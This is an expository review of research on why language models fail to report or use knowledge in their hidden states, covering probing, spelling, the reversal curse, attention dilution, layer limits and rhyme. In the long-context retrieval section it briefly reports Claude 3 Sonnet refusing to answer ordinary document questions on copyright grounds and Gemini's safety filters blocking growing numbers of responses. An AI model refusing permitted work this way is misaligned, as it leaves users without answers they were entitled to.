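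Villuri and colleagues say their result explains most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge. Their explanation fits studies that compared probes only with a model's answers. In the number comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues, for example, Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which looks like an offset. A different threshold might have corrected some of those answers.

Adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking of the answers, and so K, unchanged, so a shift of this kind does not explain the average gap of 40% that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Their probe also beat the model's own judgement of each answer, a measure very close to a YES–NO margin. The two studies may differ because of their tasks, since checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt does not require a model to retrieve an obscure fact.

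Villuri and colleagues raise a separate objection to studies in which models write their own answers. They had models write the conclusions and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Most of the wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, so they could usually be recognized from the text alone.

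How researchers decide which answers are correct can add to the problem. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while two language models acting as judges accepted 5.5%. Keyword matching depends partly on the form of the answer, so a probe that detects form appears to detect correctness. Villuri and colleagues claim only that this kind of study cannot show that the hidden states contain anything more, not that they contain nothing more. Their objection is weaker for short factual answers, since the wrong name of a bus manufacturer looks much like the right one.

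Open questions also have no single threshold to adjust. A model writing a company's name chooses among many thousands of tokens, often several times in a row. To bring out a true answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples, someone would have to raise its score above those of all other answers, which requires already knowing the true answer. Transcribing *cough* requires choosing correctly among 39 phonemes at each of three positions, and a shift in scores that corrects one position may make another wrong.

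Whether *cough* rhymes with *rough* is a yes-or-no question, however, so ChatGPT's wrong answer could come from an offset towards "yes". Researchers could test this in an open model by computing the margin for many pairs that look alike, only some of which rhyme. A high AUC would mean that the model can tell rhymes from non-rhymes but has a bad threshold. The failure that Ji and colleagues found with Chinese tones must have another cause. They compared the probabilities of a true and a false sentence, so a constant offset would have cancelled out, yet the text-only Qwen2.5 models still did little better than guessing.

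## How the form of the training text limits retrieval

A new threshold helps only if the right answer affects the model's scores. One reason it might not is that training ties a fact to the words that came before it in the text, so the model can recite the fact after one cue and fail to produce it after another. People have a mild form of this problem. Most can recite the alphabet, but many hesitate when asked which letter comes before *q*.

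### Spelling a word and picking out a letter

A capable model asked to spell *language* writes "l a n g u a g e", but such models have often failed to name its fifth letter. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) looked for the cause in four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used only single tokens of at least five letters, so that the tokenizer had not already split off any letters. Given three worked examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly, while Amber, the weakest model, spelled 58.9%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later ones.

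Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict each letter of a token from its embedding. They used small neural networks because linear probes failed. In three of the models, the probes predicted the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell with each later position. The probes were much less accurate on Amber's embeddings, even for the first letter.

They also probed, at each layer, the hidden state from which the model predicts the next letter. The probes' accuracy rose in the early layers, usually dipped, and then jumped at a layer they call the breakthrough layer, a little under halfway through Llama 3 8B. In the stronger models, accuracy was nearly perfect for every letter by the last layers. In three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer where attention to the word being spelled was highest.

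Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models read the first letter from the embedding and reconstruct the others in higher layers. But the two sets of probes had different information. To predict the third letter of *token*, the second set read a state that came after the model had written "t o", and those letters already narrow down the next one. This also suggests why spelling a word out is easier than picking out a letter. When a model spells, each letter continues a familiar sequence, but a question about the fifth letter doesn't supply the first four.

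In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) distinguished the character information a model encodes at a word from what a question about the word adds. They probed 16 open models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, both at the word itself, in sentences such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and at the end of prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". Their baseline was the best guess from the word's length and an unordered list of its letters.

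Linear probes at the word itself beat this baseline for the first, last and most frequent letter in every model. About 73% of the advantage for the last letter was already in the embedding. This seems to conflict with Hiraoka and Inui's results, possibly because Acharya and colleagues did not restrict their test to single tokens. The final token of a split word may contain only a letter or two, which makes the last letter easy to find.

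The question added information in the later layers, and more so in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter beat the baseline by 26 percentage points at the end of the question, compared with 31 at the word itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it beat the baseline by 43 points at the end of the question, compared with 34 at the word. A linear probe for the number of letters in a word did not beat the baseline at the word, but it did at the end of a question about length. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the later layers compute these answers or convert existing information into a form that a linear probe can read.

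Small open models still do badly at counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same count, usually 1, so their answers are little evidence of whether they know which letters a word contains. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurs in the word than on how the tokenizer splits it, so part of the difficulty is probably in the counting. Neither study covers the commercial models of 2026, for which letter questions may no longer be hard.

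### A hundred thousand invented people

Researchers usually cannot tell in what forms a fact appeared in training, because ordinary training text is too large to check. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing the training text themselves. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Each biography stated these facts in six sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

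The main experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model with 124 million parameters from scratch on everyone's biography.
2. Train it further on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same questions about the other half. The model has read these people's biographies but has never seen a question about them.

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
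| --- | --- |
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five reworded biographies, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| Five biographies with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five reworded biographies, facts in different orders | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly and predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. It could also learn the answers to the practice questions, but it could not answer questions about the other half of the people. Neither could a model with 682 million parameters that had seen each biography 1,350 times. More than half of the smaller model's 9.7% accuracy came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. The birth date always came straight after the name in these biographies.

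When the model trained on one biography per person had read only a person's name, probes could recover almost nothing about the employer from its hidden states. They could find the employer only at the token just before the biography named it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the whole preceding passage, including the birth date and the university. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes could find nearly all six facts before the text had stated any of them.

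The rhyme and arithmetic probes found information that was missing from the model's answers. Here, the model could not name the employer, and the probe could not find it either. The model could recite the biography, so it must have stored the employer somewhere in its parameters, but a prompt containing only the name did not bring this information into the hidden states.

Retrieval can also improve without varying the wording of each person's biography. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the practice questions into the original training, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one biography per person. In another experiment, the model answered only 4.4% of questions about people with a single biography, but 86.8% when the training data also included 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have the same effect, so the benefit seems to require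 text of a similar kind.

These were small models trained on artificial text. Allen-Zhu and Li have since reported similar results with 1-billion-parameter models and text about 20 million invented people, and they cite another group's work confirming the findings in a pretrained Llama 7B. Real training text describes obscure people in fewer wordings than famous people, which fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models have more trouble recalling rare facts.

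### Facts that a model can state but not use

In a companion paper with the same main title, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) asked other kinds of questions about the invented people and found that a model could correctly give a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", but fail when asked for only the year. In its training text, the year always followed the month and day, just as the fifth letter of *language* follows the first four when someone spells it out.

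The order of two facts could matter in the same way. When every biography named the employer before the city of work, the model did very well if it had to give the employer first and much worse if it had to give the city first.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested questions that required a judgement, using models that could name almost everyone's birth month and about 98% of majors. They trained the models on questions about up to 50,000 people and tested them on questions about 50,000 others. One question compared how "lucky" two people's majors were, based on a score from 0 to 99 that Allen-Zhu and Li had assigned to each of 100 majors.

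| Question | Guessing | Answering immediately | Writing down the facts first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that person? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is this person's major luckier than that person's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

These figures are for training on 50,000 people. With 10,000, the model was right about even months only 75.9% of the time, even though it had just twelve months to learn. Missing facts or an unlearned ranking cannot explain the failure with majors, because the model was almost always right once it had written down both majors. Including such written facts in training hardly helped when the model had to answer without first writing down the majors (55.0% correct).

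GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It could give the celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time, but when asked to compare the birth dates of two people born between 1900 and 1950, it was right 71.1% of the time. For people born between 1900 and 1910, the figure was 52.3%. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this figure was lower because the training text contained fewer examples for that decade, but dates within one decade are also closer together, which makes them harder to compare.

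However, GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in its prompt had an even sum without writing the sum down. Its difficulty was in applying an operation to facts it had learned in training.

### The reversal curse

A model trained on a statement in one direction often cannot answer a question that requires the other direction. For example, it may know who Tom Cruise's mother is and still fail to name her son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this problem its name. A failure counts as the reversal curse only if the reverse statement is valid, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Mother of" reverses to "child of", but "dogs are mammals" does not imply that mammals are dogs.

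Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another always put the description first. A third set presented each fact in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. They paraphrased each fact 30 times without changing its order, then tested the model on the first two sets by giving it either the name or the description and asking for the other.

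| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters. The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama 7B also failed on reversed questions.

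When given a description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. The corrections that worked for Qwen3-0.6B could not help here, because no new threshold could separate the correct name from a random one.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. Their models could almost never name an invented person, even when the question gave every other fact about that person and asked only for the first name. Varying the wording and order of the training text did not help unless some facts came before the name.

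According to Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt, so the failure is not one of logic. When both names are in the prompt, the model's attention heads can copy information from either one. To recall a fact from training, the model has to find the missing name using only the name in the question.

The evidence from real people is harder to interpret. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. But they had selected pairs for which GPT-4 could already answer in one direction, which exaggerates the difference. GPT-4's training may also have made it less likely to reveal information about private individuals.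 That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 1 models without such training were also better at naming parents than children.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with text it had probably memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Newer models do much better on reversed questions about facts, though Calderon and colleagues still found a gap in GPT-5 with thinking turned off.

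### Why reversal fails and what helps

Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation based on training. When the text reads "A is B", training adjusts the model to make B more likely after A. This may add information about B to the model's representation of A. This step does not require the model to predict A from B, so its representation of B need not change. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reviews more specific causes that others have proposed, including asymmetric weights and entangled representations of concepts.

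Training in both directions helps, as expected if the direction of prediction is the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, got about 80% of one set of reversed questions right, while Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse, keeping names and similar phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. The identity-bridge paper claims that adding certain examples to the training data is enough, without changing the training method.

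*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested which part of such training matters by hiding parts of each statement and training models to restore them. On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B 45.0%. When training never hid the name or phrase that came first, both scored 0%. The models could find the first item from the second only if training had required them to predict the first.

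These results also weaken Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier conclusion that BERT-like models cannot solve the problem. They based it on their own version of BERT, which could not reliably extract facts even in the original direction. It had learned to restore a hidden word from its neighbours, such as *Platforms* from *Meta*, and did not link the company to the person. This does not seem to prevent BERT from learning the short, isolated statements that Coda-Forno and colleagues used.

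A model that can recall a fact in both directions may have one record that it can reach from either end, or two separate records. Coda-Forno and colleagues favour separate records, because the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably tell the step between a fact and its reverse apart from the steps between that fact and some other facts.

The distance between the states is weak evidence on its own, because Coda-Forno and colleagues measured them at the point where the model predicts the answer. One state prepares the model to write B and the other to write A, so they would probably differ even if the model had a single record. The probe result is more informative, though Coda-Forno and colleagues note that it does not rule out a nonlinear link between the two.

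### A dictionary entry in the middle of a poem

A dictionary gives the word first and the transcription second, as in *tough* /tʌf/. A model that learned the sound of *tough* only from such entries might transcribe it correctly when asked but fail to use the sound to find a rhyme when the word ends a line of verse. This is a hypothesis, but the experiments with invented facts suggest several ways it could happen.

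The model might not represent the sound in its hidden states when it reads the poem, just as a person's name alone was not enough to retrieve the employer. This is unlikely for common English words, because McLaughlin and colleagues decoded phonemes from Llama's embeddings, which are the same in every context. The hypothesis fits the Chinese results better, since Ji and colleagues found that initials and finals became easier to decode when the prompt mentioned pronunciation.

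Finding a rhyme also reverses the order of a dictionary entry, because the model has to get from the ending /ʌf/ to words that have it, such as *stuff*. Models did poorly on a similar task in Yue, Shen and Lu's benchmark, which was to recover Chinese idioms from characters that sound the same. But that task also requires a model to ignore what the characters mean, so the direction of retrieval may not be the main problem.

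To judge whether *cough* and *tough* rhyme, a model must compare two facts, as in the question about majors. It could therefore transcribe both words correctly and still get the comparison wrong.

Models may also have less trouble with pronunciation than with invented biographies. Spelling predicts much of how a word sounds, whereas nothing about the name Anya Briar Forger predicts her employer. Common words appear in rhymes, puns and misspellings as well as in dictionaries, and this variety may make their sounds easier to retrieve. The benefit could extend to rare words, as it did to people with only one biography. The hypothesis is most plausible for rare, irregularly spelled words whose sounds appear in the training text only as transcriptions.

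Neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Berglund and colleagues studied pronunciation. McLaughlin and colleagues, Liao and Shi, and Ji and colleagues did, but they used existing models and did not control the forms in which those models had learned each word's sound. So none of these studies tests the hypothesis.

Researchers could test whether the form of the training text limits retrieval by inventing words with unpredictable pronunciations and training a model on two groups of them. For the first group, the training text would contain only transcriptions. For the second, it would also contain rhyming verse, but without the rhyming pairs used in the final test. If the model then transcribed both groups equally well but found rhymes mainly for the second, the form of the training text would be the likely cause of the difference.

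## How attention and depth limit what reaches the output

A model may have learned a word's sound from rhymes and dictionaries and still give a wrong answer about it. The model can use this information only if attention heads carry it from the word to the position where the model predicts the next token, early enough for the remaining layers to process it.

### The attention formula

At every position, an attention head multiplies the hidden state by three matrices learned in training. The results are three vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, then uses the results to average the values:

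score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / Σₘ exp(score(*i*, *m*))

output(*i*) = Σⱼ weight(*i*, *j*) × *v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key, and both sums run over all positions up to *i*. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Another matrix converts the output into a change to the hidden state at position *i*. In the prompt for rhymes with *clean*, the phoneme mover head gives *clean* a high weight because the query at the colon matches that word's key.

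A claim that attention limits a model could mean any of four things. A head moves only what training has taught it to match and copy, so information about a word's vowel stays at that word's position if no query matches it. Even a good match can get a small weight when thousands of other tokens compete with it, which is called dilution. A head also has limited capacity. In Llama-3.2-1B, it passes on 64 numbers computed from a hidden state of 2,048, and if it attends to two words at once, it outputs a mixture of their values. Finally, a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, 16 in this model, and a head can copy only what earlier layers have computed.

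Sixty-four numbers are enough to encode a few phonemes. Capacity is more likely to matter when one position needs several kinds of information at once, such as a word's sound, its meaning and its place in the verse.

### Learning where to attend

In long multiplication, training seems to leave attention heads without the right matches. To multiply 36 × 59 by hand, we start with 6 × 9 = 54, write 4 and carry 5. The tens digit needs two products and the carry. They add up to 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 5 = 62, so we write 2 and carry 6. The leading digits are 3 × 5 + 6 = 21, which makes the answer 2124. With longer numbers, a middle digit depends on many pairs of digits from both numbers, and on a carry that depends on all the digits to its right. A model that writes the answer from left to right needs all these products and carries before it writes the first digit.

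*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyzes a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that had learned to multiply. It was trained with implicit chain-of-thought, in which a model practises with written working and later answers without it. The analysis found that the model had learned the long-range links between digits that multiplication requires. The paper concludes that standard training on next-token prediction does not encourage a model to learn these links. Since a transformer learned them under different training, the attention formula itself does not rule them out.

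*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that integer multiplication seems to need long-range links only because numbers are written in a line. If the products of the digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This does not directly help a language model, which receives text in a line, but it suggests that an input format can create a difficulty that the task itself does not have. Liao and Shi changed the input format for questions about sound by putting slashes between letters, which helped their probes but did not reliably improve the models' answers about rhyme.

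### One relevant token among thousands

Suppose the relevant token's score is 5 higher than every other token's. Since e⁵ is about 148, the relevant token's weight among *n* tokens is about 148 / (148 + *n* − 1).

| Tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Its value compared with all others combined | Advantage needed to keep a weight of 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.60 | 15 to 1 | 5.0 |
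| 1,000 | 0.13 | 4.7 to 1 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 1.5 to 1 | 9.6 |

The weight alone may overstate the dilution. The third column assumes that the other tokens' value vectors are equally long and point in unrelated directions, so they largely cancel out and their combined length grows only with the square root of their number. Under this assumption, the relevant token still contributes more than all the others together at 10,000 tokens, despite its weight of 0.015. Real values are not random, so the true ratio could be lower.

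A model can counter dilution by learning larger score advantages, which must grow by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls the problem "softmax crowding", after the formula for the weights, and argues that transformers struggle to maintain the necessary advantage. It concludes that models cannot make effective use of all the text they nominally accept, and calls this a "mathematical necessity". The arithmetic does not support that conclusion, because a finite advantage is enough for any given length, and even a million tokens would require an advantage of only 14.2. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such advantages. Several heads can also search for the same item, and some models restrict certain layers to a window of recent tokens, so that fewer tokens compete.

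The same formula makes counting hard in a different way. If a head attends equally to a row of 1s, the average of ten identical values is the same as the average of a thousand, so the output doesn't depend on how many there are. Adding a single 0 to the row helps only a little. With ten 1s, the 0 gets a weight of 1/11, and with eleven it gets 1/12, a difference of 0.0076. Between a thousand 1s and a thousand and one, the difference is about 0.000001, which rounding can erase. A model can get the length of a row from the position of its last token, but this does not give the number of 1s in a mixture of 1s and 0s.

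Barbero and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, found failures of this kind in Google's Gemini 1.5. The model failed at adding up a row of 1s, counting the 1s in rows with and without 0s, and counting how often a word appears in a sentence. It also failed at copying, that is, recalling one or more tokens from the prompt. Barbero and colleagues attribute such failures to "over-squashing", the loss of information when many tokens have to fit into one vector. Their evidence for this cause is less direct than their evidence for the failures, because they could examine the hidden states only of Gemma, a different Google model whose weights are public.

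Over-squashing could also be one reason GPT-4 did so badly at counting the syllables in a sentence. But Suvarna and colleagues had only the model's answers, so they could not trace the errors to a cause.

### Finding the passage but not giving the answer

A model that fails to report an item from a long input may still have located it. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, tested this in small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In one task, the prompt listed 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given identifier. In another, the prompt contained a question and 30 documents, only one of which held the answer. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to predict the needed item's position, such as 57th among the pairs.

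With the identifiers, there was always a layer where the probe found the right pair almost perfectly, including when the model gave a wrong answer or replied that the item was missing. With the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model. The identifiers and documents used to test the probes were absent from the training data, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

The identifier finding is evidence that dilution is not the whole explanation. A hundred such pairs take up thousands of tokens, yet information about the right pair reached the last position. But the probe recovered only that pair's location. To answer, the model also has to copy 32 random digits and letters in the right order, and a single error makes the answer wrong. Lu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that locating an item and reproducing it are different abilities.

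They also found that the models answered less accurately when the probe's accuracy peaked in a later layer. The models took more layers to locate information in the middle of a prompt than information near the start. Locating it late might leave too few layers to produce the answer, but they did not intervene to test this. Placing the information in the middle of a long prompt could instead cause both the delay and the errors.

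Some failures with long inputs have little to do with attention. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on questions accompanied by retrieved documents. As the inputs grew, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer, citing copyright concerns. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed consistent up to two million tokens, except that its safety filters blocked a growing number of responses. DBRX, an open model, tended to summarise the documents instead of answering the question.

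There is less evidence on newer models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 review, reports poor performance beyond 100,000 tokens, but the tests it cites date from 2024 and are weak evidence about the models of 2026. In one of those tests, models often could not connect facts scattered over only 2,000 tokens. Length is probably not the main problem there, since connecting facts takes several steps even in a short prompt.

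### Running out of layers

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find that John Lennon performed the song, then that Yoko Ono was his wife. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. They focused on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They also removed questions that a model could answer without the name of the song or without the word "performer", since these might not require both steps.

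The researchers read a hidden state by copying it into a second prompt, in which the model describes a series of names, and checking which name the model wrote. At the last token of the starting entity, such as *Imagine*, this method recovered the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases, usually from an early layer. The final answer, such as Yoko Ono, appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate and final answers first appeared at layers 8.9 and 13.5 on average when the model answered correctly. When it failed, they appeared at layers 11.9 and 17.2 on average, if at all.

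Biran and colleagues propose that the model sometimes finds Lennon too late. The fact about his wife may be stored in early layers, which the model has already passed, and the later layers may not contain it. They tested this by "back-patching":

1. Run the question and save the hidden state at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, and insert the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer.
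3. Let the rest of the forward pass continue as usual.

This sends the information through some of the layers a second time. It corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The model had the facts it needed in all of these cases, so the result is consistent with it having run out of suitable layers.

However, as in Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiment, a question counted as corrected if any of the possible copies worked. A model with 32 layers allows nearly 500 such copies, so some of these corrections could be luck. The timing evidence is also uneven, because in two of the six models the first name appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

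In 33% to 65% of the failures, the method also recovered the correct final answer from the last position of the prompt. The model may have found the answer in the first run and then failed to give it. Or the first run may have left the lookup unfinished, and the further layers that the copied state passes through in the second prompt completed it.

### Which contents a model can put into words

Larger models can now do several steps in one forward pass. In a study of Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined the intermediate results and asked which internal contents a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the hidden state *h* at one layer affects the final hidden state at the same position and later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix *J* for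 each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens gives each token the score

*w* · (*J* *h*)

where *w* is the token's stored vector. A high score means that *h* tends to make the model write the token, either immediately or later. The logit lens is the same calculation without *J*.

Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a hidden state that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reconstruct. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in hidden states. Their main claim is that a model can report what is in the J-space and reason flexibly with it, while much routine processing happens elsewhere. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that a neuroscience theory proposes for conscious thought, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

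One test of two-step recall used questions such as how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. The lens showed *spider* in the middle layers, and replacing its direction with the one for *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer matching the new intermediate 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the *spider* direction probably did not just encode the answer 8. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. A long enough calculation of this kind would need more layers than the model has.

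The experiment most relevant to hidden information concerns line length. Claude can continue a text whose lines break at a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. The same replacement changed its answer to 65. Results were similar across 11 passages. Claude used the line length under both prompts, but the length entered the J-space only when Claude was asked for it.

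The same division appeared when the information was in the J-space all along. After researchers replaced *Spanish* with *French* there, Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Attention heads help a model report what its hidden states contain. Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept into Claude's hidden states at a user's message, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they switched off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that best relay J-space contents. Switching off the same number of random heads caused no such drop. The J-space also holds only a few unrelated things at a time. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of them at any point, and only one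 or two in any single layer.

Some of the link between the J-space and the model's output follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. The inside part held only 6% to 7% of the variation. This is stronger evidence that the J-space has a special role in what the model reports.

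*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. Nanda and two collaborators reproduced several of the findings in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, but in that model, swapping the answer to a two-step question always worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, because pairs such as France and Paris are so closely related that the model did not need a separate second lookup. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, which he thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. Four other commentators,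 including Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, consider the case for a global workspace "not conclusive".

The lens may also be poorly suited to pronunciation. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a vowel such as /ʌ/ may have no such token. Its readings are also mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, whereas McLaughlin and colleagues found phonemes in Llama's embeddings, which come before the first layer. The model could therefore represent and use a vowel that does not appear in the lens.

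Still, the line-length experiment resembles Kim and Lee's finding that models use a word's first sound to choose *a* or *an*, but don't use it in the same way when they answer questions about sound. Llama uses vowels to find rhymes, and this information could likewise help with routine writing without reaching its answers to questions. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this.

### Ending a line on a rhyme

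To end a line of verse on a rhyme, a model has to get through several steps, and different limits could apply to each.

| Step | Limits that could apply | Evidence from rhyme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the earlier word that the line has to rhyme with | What heads have learned to match; dilution in a long poem | Heads in Llama and Gemma attend to this word in short prompts |
| Work out how that word sounds | Number of layers, if the tokenizer has split the word | Llama's embeddings encode the phonemes of single-token words |
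| Carry the sound to the end of the new line | What heads have learned to copy; capacity | Switching off three heads stops Llama from giving single-token rhymes |
| Turn the sound into possible words | Number of layers | In 25 of 100 runs, Llama's main rhyming head favoured the right sounds but no correct rhyme was among the top ten tokens |
| Choose a word that fits the sense, and lead up to it | Capacity; number of layers | Changing a planned word can change the words before it in Claude |

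Interventions on pronunciation support only part of this account. McLaughlin and colleagues showed which heads carry the sound in Llama, but not why the process sometimes fails. In the 25 runs where the right sounds did not lead to a rhyme, the information was lost after the head acted in layer 12 of 16. There may have been too few layers left to use it, or words that fit the prompt in other ways may have competed with the rhyme.

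Dilution is an unlikely cause of those failures. The prompt for *clean* has about twelve tokens, so a score advantage of 5 would give the right token an attention weight of about 0.93. The evidence that dilution or late lookups cause errors comes from other tasks, so applying it to rhyme is an inference. The idea that a vowel can guide a model's writing without the model being able to report it is also an inference.

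The last row of the table concerns planning more than sound. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the Jacobian lens showed *fight* at the start of Claude's next line, which ended in "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced *fight* with *light*, the line ended in "the morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it. But *night*, *fight* and *light* rhyme and all end in "-ight", so the swap does not show whether Claude chose the rhyme by sound or by spelling.

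The last stage is different when a model judges whether *cough* and *tough* rhyme, because it has to find both vowels, bring them to one position and compare them before it writes "yes" or "no". If the tokenizer has split one of the words, its vowel may arrive several layers after the other. This resembles the two-step questions about facts, where a model can do each step separately but may fail to combine them. But Biran and colleagues tested only facts, so a shortage of layers is only a possible explanation for the chatbots' errors unless back-patching also works on rhyme questions.

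## What changes when the model writes its knowledge down first

If a model works out the vowel of *cough* in layer 20, only layers 21 and above can use it, even at later positions. If the model writes the vowel down, the written token becomes input to the next forward pass, so every layer can use it. Biran and colleagues did something similar by copying a late hidden state into an earlier layer. A model that writes "John Lennon" before naming his wife makes his name available to every layer without that intervention.

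Writing also lengthens the computation. A model with 32 layers that answers immediately has 32 sequential steps. If it writes ten tokens first, it has up to 320 more. However, each token carries only one choice from the vocabulary to the next pass, which is far less information than a hidden state contains.

### Finding a rhyme for *cough* on paper

A model could find a rhyme for *cough* in four written steps:

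1. Transcribe the word: K AO F.
2. Keep the stressed vowel and everything after it: AO F.
3. List some candidates: *off*, *trough*, *tough* and *loaf*.
4. Transcribe each candidate and compare its ending with AO F.

| Candidate | Transcription | Ending | Rhymes with *cough* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | AO F | AO F | Yes |
| trough | T R AO F | AO F | Yes |
| tough | T AH F | AH F | No |
| loaf | L OW F | OW F | No |

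Once the model has written down the endings, it can compare them just by matching symbols in the prompt. It can also list promising words and retrieve the sound of each one, going from word to sound as a dictionary entry does, instead of starting from the sound AO F and having to find words that contain it.

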